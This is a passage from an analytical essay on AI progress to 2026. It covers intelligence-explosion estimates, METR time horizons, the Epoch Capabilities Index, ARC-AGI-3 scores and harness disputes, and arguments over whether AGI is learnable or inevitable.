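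Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high, and that research as a whole gains less than the tasks people do with AI. They concluded that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself.

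Their conclusion is sensitive to the first term, the rate of software progress. They use a threefold rate from the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all software. With the tenfold rate and the same growth in effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. One plausible substitution can therefore reverse the result, so the calculation can't settle whether an explosion has begun. The tenfold rate doesn't prove that one has, because the new result combines two generous figures and effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

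The threshold could also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If so, an average over the last sixteen points understates the gain from the next one.

Acceleration might also be brief. If AI learns to improve only some of the processes that contribute to the cost of running an AI system, progress would speed up and then stall until the others improved. Or AI capabilities might improve faster mainly in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much less in other work.

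Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips for training, experiments and automated researchers. Epoch AI stresses that software and hardware together could produce accelerating growth under much weaker conditions than software alone. This wider feedback loop is slower because chips and power stations take time to build, so it loses much of the speed advantage expected from software.

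### Naam's case from diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Much of that gap could come from the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace Anthropic's fourfold gain, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

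Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains by AI bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. His claim about resources is probably right, but it does not by itself rule out an explosion, since each doubling needs more research than the last even when r is 1.25. Rising resource needs count against an explosion only if they outpace what better AI adds, so his numerical estimate of the loop matters more than the general pattern.

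That estimate has the same weakness as the one it draws on: it treats AI's recent contribution as a guide to the next few years. The loop would have to become five times stronger to run away, which is a long way off if its strength is stable, but perhaps not if it grows quickly as AI takes over the tasks that now slow research down. Naam allows for this possibility, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. He calls for better data.

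AI companies could supply much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and comparing people with AI in randomised trials. To test the hardware bottleneck directly, companies could give some teams more researchers and others more computation, then measure which made faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive, and propose using AI labour in place of people or asking managers what result they would expect.

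The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, replied that the case rests on many assumptions and that he was agnostic about it. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be superhuman in most or all respects, whether or not there is ever an intelligence explosion.

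## Whether AI has crossed human level on the charts, 2023 to 2026

AI's ability has risen quickly on most of the charts that forecasters use, whether or not AI is speeding up its own improvement. Judging whether it has crossed human level also requires a human baseline, a score that someone has chosen to represent human performance. Forecasters in 2026 relied mostly on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and neither has a human baseline. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 does have one, and the best AI systems reached it during the year.

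### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR calculates it in three steps, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has to use experts' estimates instead.
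2. METR runs the AI system six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours. When it succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

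The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both from METR's data, with 95% confidence ranges.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

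Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. This difference could be chance, because the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. But the gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, still fails one in five tasks that take a person 70 minutes. If its curve held up to 99% success, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR publishes no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

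A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks, some of which a model may always complete and others always fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

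### The trend and where it stops being readable

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. On the new figures, the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The first rate multiplies the horizon about 17-fold a year and the second about 3.3-fold. Estimates for individual models are uncertain. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes because the tasks had changed, not the model. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

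METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date. METR didn't try fitting an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve is almost no help in estimating its ceiling, as the first section's worked example showed. The trend supports the premise that machine ability is rising, but it can't show that the rise will continue to any particular level.

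The chart also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system's horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results can move the estimate a long way. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already this uncertain, with a range from 5 to 60 hours. Metavert reports that in early October the page still listed no later update.

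### No human line on the time horizon

The chart doesn't give a time horizon for people. METR measures tasks by how long people take to complete them and leaves out the people who fail, so there is no human success rate to compare with the AI's. Drawing a line for human level therefore requires choosing a task length. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each chosen length from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, if either of the two measured rates continued.

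| Chosen human line | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 4.3 years |
| A career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 3.1 years | 7.4 years |

Setting the human-level line at a career instead of a month makes it about 480 times as long, but delays the crossing by only two to five years if growth stays exponential. The exact line therefore hardly matters. Whether such long tasks represent human work matters much more. METR uses "1,000-hour task" to mean work such as fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count, since a thousand people could each do one.

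METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The people it pays to do its tasks start with little knowledge of the project, as a new freelancer would, so they probably take longer than a professional who knows the work. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is 100 times shorter but grows at the same pace, AI will reach a given horizon there only 1.6 years later at the faster rate, or 3.9 years later at the slower one.

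A model's time horizon also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on other tasks without written reasoning and estimated its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did so well that the tasks could hardly measure its horizon. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons might reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

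### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many more tests, although few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one. The harder test is then about 2 units more difficult. If a later model takes only the harder test and scores 88%, its capability is about 2 units above the first model's, and the formula predicts a score of about 98% on the easier test. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that have no test in common, provided other models link the tests.

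The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling them all also leaves the predicted scores unchanged if the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. If doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the 20-point gap corresponds to a roughly 22-fold increase in computation.

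The ECI can show that a new model is better than an old one, but not how either compares with people, because no person has an ECI score. Researchers could give people the same benchmarks, but many of the tests require expert knowledge. A good physicist might fail the programming tests that a good programmer passes, so a single score would describe either of them badly.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

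Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Testing the predictions guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data.

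Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fitted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

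The logistic formula affects this result, since another formula could space the same models differently. The choice of zero and unit can't create the result, because shifting or stretching a scale evenly doesn't bend a straight line.

A switch to a steeper line looks like Ord's example of a single step to a faster pace, which is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But several curves that keep accelerating fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't rule out an explosion. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

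### A human line on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in the series of puzzle benchmarks that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. It consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the score compares machines with people. On each level it is

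(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. Time spent thinking costs nothing. Later levels count for more, and a machine gains nothing by being more efficient than the person.

The best models scored close to zero when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a revised paper in April. The foundation had planned to stop each model once it had taken five times as many actions as a human. Under that rule, any completed level earns at least 4%, so a total of 0.50% means that the models failed nearly every level rather than completing them slowly.

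| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.50% (revised) |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
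| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The results from October onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure per model without separating the two harnesses, so they are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. After GPT-5.6's result, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would bring scores to the benchmark's ceiling by the end of the year, and this extrapolation proved correct.

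Percentages make the rise look more sudden than it was, because they compress changes near 0% and 100%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), correct for this. On that scale, progress was very fast but did not jump in September. The best score rose by 2.8 between launch and GPT-5.6, by another 1.6 with Opus 5, and by another 1.4 with Astra on the Standard harness.

### Two harnesses and two groups of people

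A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it remembers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Changing the harness affected the score more than adding reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The article also acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

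OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already objected to that 7.8% result, calling it puzzling for a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet answers that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness made for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should succeed with it.

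The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing a model with people. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. Testing a model this way is useful, but the human players did not have that restriction.

The human baseline also changed. At launch, it was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players on each game. In its September analysis, ARC Prize used the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which is usually an easier standard. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, a machine that needs 15 scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at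 puzzles. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It has clearly passed ordinary first-time players at these games, but this does not show that it is better than the best human players.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 on a set of at most 110 games, since 25 of the 135 are public demonstrations. That is at least $170 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra meets the efficiency requirement if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money.

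The first half is harder to judge from one kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, said this is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but doesn't claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

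### Whether models differ along one dimension

A single index makes most sense if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models, as psychologists did among people. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models, accounting for about 66% of the variation on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call this factor achievement, since it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few components and used them to predict how models would do on other tasks.

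Later studies mostly support one large factor with smaller ones beneath it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, but it didn't fully explain how some pairs of tests were related. Scores on mathematics and on a broad knowledge test rose together more than the factor predicted, probably because the knowledge test includes science and mathematics. After allowing for the factor, models that scored higher on a test of common sense tended to score lower on a test of factual accuracy.

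Late in 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension, besides general capability, in the organisation's benchmark data. He named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Relative to their general level, these models were better at work that requires a series of actions and worse at mathematics and interpreting images. The general dimension was much larger, but the second suggests that two models with the same ECI score can suit different jobs.

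A large first factor is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it sounds. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate strongly because both grow with age. Size plays a similar role for language models. Developers train them on much the same internet text, and models with more parameters and computation do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of published results seemed to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that treated size separately removed that factor, fitted the data better and better predicted results on new tests.

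The first factor can account for less of the variation in test scores simply because the models being compared are closer in size, even if none has become more specialised. Suppose four test scores each depend on a model's size and on a skill peculiar to that test, and the four skills are unrelated. If size produces nine times as much variation as each skill does, any two tests correlate at 0.9, and the first factor accounts for 92.5% of the variation. If the models are closer in size, so that size produces only as much variation as each skill, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first factor's share to 62.5%.

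Those figures are close to a real result. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied a similar method to four benchmarks in successive periods. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets this drop as specialisation emerging beneath general ability. That may be right, since reasoning models did improve most at mathematics and similar work. But the later figure comes from only four models, and three factors can always account for all the differences among four models. Krakauer accepts that so few models can't confirm a second factor. The drop could also come from comparing models of similar strength, or from tests that had become too easy to separate them.

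Krakauer notes two further reasons that AI test scores correlate, both mostly absent from human testing. Developers design each new model to beat the last ones, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Developers also see the benchmarks and train for them.

Even if a single general factor explained all the variation in ability among models, they could still pass people at different times on different abilities. People's relative strengths may be completely different from those the models share. Suppose two abilities start at the same level and double every year in every model, so that one factor accounts for all the variation. If human ability is 8 times the starting level in the first and 1,024 times in the second, models reach human level after 3 years in the first and 10 years in the second.

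### A definition with a human level for each ability

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure that profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both breadth and skill, and they took their list of abilities from the hierarchy that psychologists developed from Carroll's work. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

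As in the earlier example of three abilities, the total hides how uneven the scores are. GPT-5 earned full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A later system with full marks in everything except memory storage, where it still scored zero, would total 90%, although it would forget each day's work. The total also depends on the choice to weight all areas equally. If memory storage counted for half, GPT-5's score would fall to about 32%.

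Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their definition requires the human level in every area, and the percentage only summarises the distance left. But their bar is a well-educated adult, which is lower than an expert, so full marks in mathematics do not mean that GPT-5 had matched mathematicians. The score also stops at the adult level, so it can't show how far a machine has gone beyond it. The ECI has the opposite weakness, since it extends above human level but doesn't mark where that level is.

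Models that score about the same on an easy test can also differ on a harder one. On ARC-AGI-1, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% in November 2026, two points behind GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 2.55%. This doesn't prove that the two tests measure separate abilities, because a hard test can separate models that both score near the maximum on an easy one. But anyone who had used ARC-AGI-1 as the threshold for human-level ability would have concluded that both models had passed it.

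By the end of 2026, AI had therefore passed some human baselines, including that of ordinary first-time players on ARC-AGI-3, but the published charts did not show it ahead of people across the whole range of cognitive work. Even in programming, one of its best subjects, the results are less favorable when maintainers do the grading. In a study listed among METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In December, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but ARC-AGI-3 could not have shown such a loss because GPT-6.2 already had a perfect score.

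## Whether possible means inevitable, 2022 to 2026

AI had not matched people across the whole range of cognitive work by the end of 2026, but many people thought it was bound to. Calling AGI inevitable can mean any of three things:

- Nothing in physics or computation prevents it.
- Present trends lead to it if they continue.
- No decision by people or governments will stop it.

The claim that artificial general intelligence is possible and the claim that it is inevitable need separate evidence. A crewed landing on Mars, for example, breaks no law of physics, but that doesn't make it inevitable.

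### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Harris argued that general intelligence must be possible in machines because brains are made of ordinary matter. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program in practice by training on data.

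They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples are free and contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and at least one suitable program is small enough to fit in her computer's memory. Her task is to find a program A for which

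Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that people might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeded 26% of the time could pass. Her method can fail to find such a program on some attempts, provided its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

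Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this easy-looking task is intractable, by which they mean NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size n, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. When n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 of them, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. Those 10³⁰ steps would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

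The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The input consists of strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or whether no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

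Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If her best program after several attempts clearly beat a coin toss, she would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have such a method.

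van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but fails rigorous tests. They also reject building a mind in pieces, with one system for language and another for perception, say. If engineers could learn the pieces quickly and join them quickly, they would have a quick way to learn the whole, which contradicts the theorem.

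### What the proof assumes about people

The theorem applies to a learner that must cope with any distribution of data, but human behaviour is one particular distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, argues that the proof depends on conflating the two. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia could not then use it to solve that problem, so the proof would not reach its contradiction. If the task is instead to learn any possible distribution, the theorem only means that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

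Human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people respond to contain objects made of recognisable parts. Guerzhoy shows the problem with a proof that ignores such structure. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable. But AlexNet had already learned to do this when it won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

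Boolean satisfiability, one of the problems in Grace's study, is also NP-hard, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables, because those formulas are far from the worst case. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of a problem, and van Rooij and colleagues do not prove that human behaviour is among them.

A defender might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hardest cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps, while the task may be impossible but uninteresting if they don't. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but no person could predict them without the key either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim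 that a repair is impossible. He says he hasn't proved AGI to be learnable, and agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

His main objection is correct, so the theorem does not show that AGI is out of reach. Language models also seem to count against the claim that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, since they predict the next word of human text far better than chance. van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only part of human behaviour, and that their theorem concerns how the computation needed grows as situations become more complex. But an AGI system wouldn't have to behave like a person. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games.

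Their argument does expose a gap in the case for inevitability, because nobody has shown that a method exists for finding AGI in a realistic time. As Walsh pointed out, extra speed barely helps when the work grows exponentially, so fast software adaptation can't make an impossible search possible. But if a good method exists, fast adaptation helps developers find it sooner by letting them try many designs. The design matters a great deal. For example, Guerzhoy notes that the networks used for images are thought to learn easily because their built-in assumptions suit natural images.

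### Curves drawn through history

People who expect AGI because of present trends have to decide which trends will last. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the rate at which coal output doubled, predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini treat him as a neglected forerunner of Vinge and Kurzweil, and argue that forecasts of this kind depend more on a view of history than on technical knowledge of AI.

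Sceptics who fit a different curve can also be wrong. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it later passed 90%. Internet use cannot exceed 100% of the population, but nobody knows the limit for technology as a whole, so an S-curve for technology is as much an assumption as an exponential.

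Surveying experts doesn't remove these assumptions. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and based his dates for human-level AI partly on surveys of AI researchers, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those researchers had absorbed the same view of history. In the survey they examine, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's organisers had run. People who attend a conference on AGI probably take the idea more seriously than most.

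Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it there, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster than obstacles, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and stagnates if obstacles grow faster. Sceptics point to a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every thirteen years. This decline implies stagnation only if research effort, including any from AI, grows too slowly to offset it.

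Economists have begun to estimate the returns parameter, which describes the balance between innovations and obstacles, though their estimates are still poor. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they suggest that science may never settle these questions.

Fast software adaptation contributes most to this version of inevitability. It makes the trend steep, so the machine reaches any given level sooner if the trend holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will hold.

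### Ability and use

AI can also become capable much faster than people put it to use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from product development and adoption. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors alone. They also had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

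The essay's figures show that counting users can overstate how much people use generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Although a company can release a new model to everyone in a day, its customers need time to change their habits and learn where the model fails.

Mistakes slow adoption further where they have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what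 it does dependably.

This gap can hold back ability as well as use, because a system that can learn only from real work learns slowly when adoption is slow. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but developers could not put thousands of unsafe cars on public roads, so the same process took more than two decades.

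The essay is therefore strongest on when AI will transform the economy. By its own account, its reasoning applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so AGI could arrive years before most employers used it. If AGI is defined as performing every economically valuable task, rather than matching a fixed list of human abilities, the requirements keep changing, because automated tasks become cheap and people turn to other tasks.

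Slow adoption also offers little protection against an intelligence explosion, because the most important adopter would be an AI company, which can use its own model without waiting for hospitals, regulators or factory owners.

### Technologies that people held back

Most forecasts leave room for human choice, and Harris's and Chalmers's did so explicitly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people worried about dangerous AI so rarely considered preventing it. The usual plan was to build a safe superintelligent machine before somebody else built a deadly one. She thought it at least as natural to avoid building such machines while nobody knew how dangerous they would be.

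Katja Grace's examples of restraint include nuclear energy, medical research, geoengineering, recreational drugs and new methods of reproduction, according to Matuschak's notes, which are also titled *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Safety concerns have slowed all of these, though they probably have large economic value. Matuschak also notes Grace's complaint about a double standard, that people who hope to build something like a god tend to give up on a slowdown because coordination seems hard.

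Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and by 2018 Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys with the same basic technique. Cloning a person is therefore probably feasible, but dozens of countries ban it and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. In a neighbouring field, scientists have shown restraint even after a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him.

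These cases refute the general claim that people build whatever they can, but most are examples of delay. Nuclear power did spread, though more slowly than it might have. Cloning is also unusually easy to give up, because a cloned child would give its makers no advantage over their rivals for twenty years, if ever. A better AI system can start earning money or finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers within weeks.

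### Why competition might make AI different

Vinge's main argument in 1993 was that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning these advances only ensures "someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors were convinced that it was.

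Whether belief has this effect depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back, and one of them values the outcomes as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

This company likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to stop. If it thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 3 − 3p on average and racing is worth 2 − p, so holding back is better when p is below one half. A company convinced that the race is unstoppable will therefore join it, and its rival may reason the same way. Inspections could end the race by assuring each company that the other is holding back.

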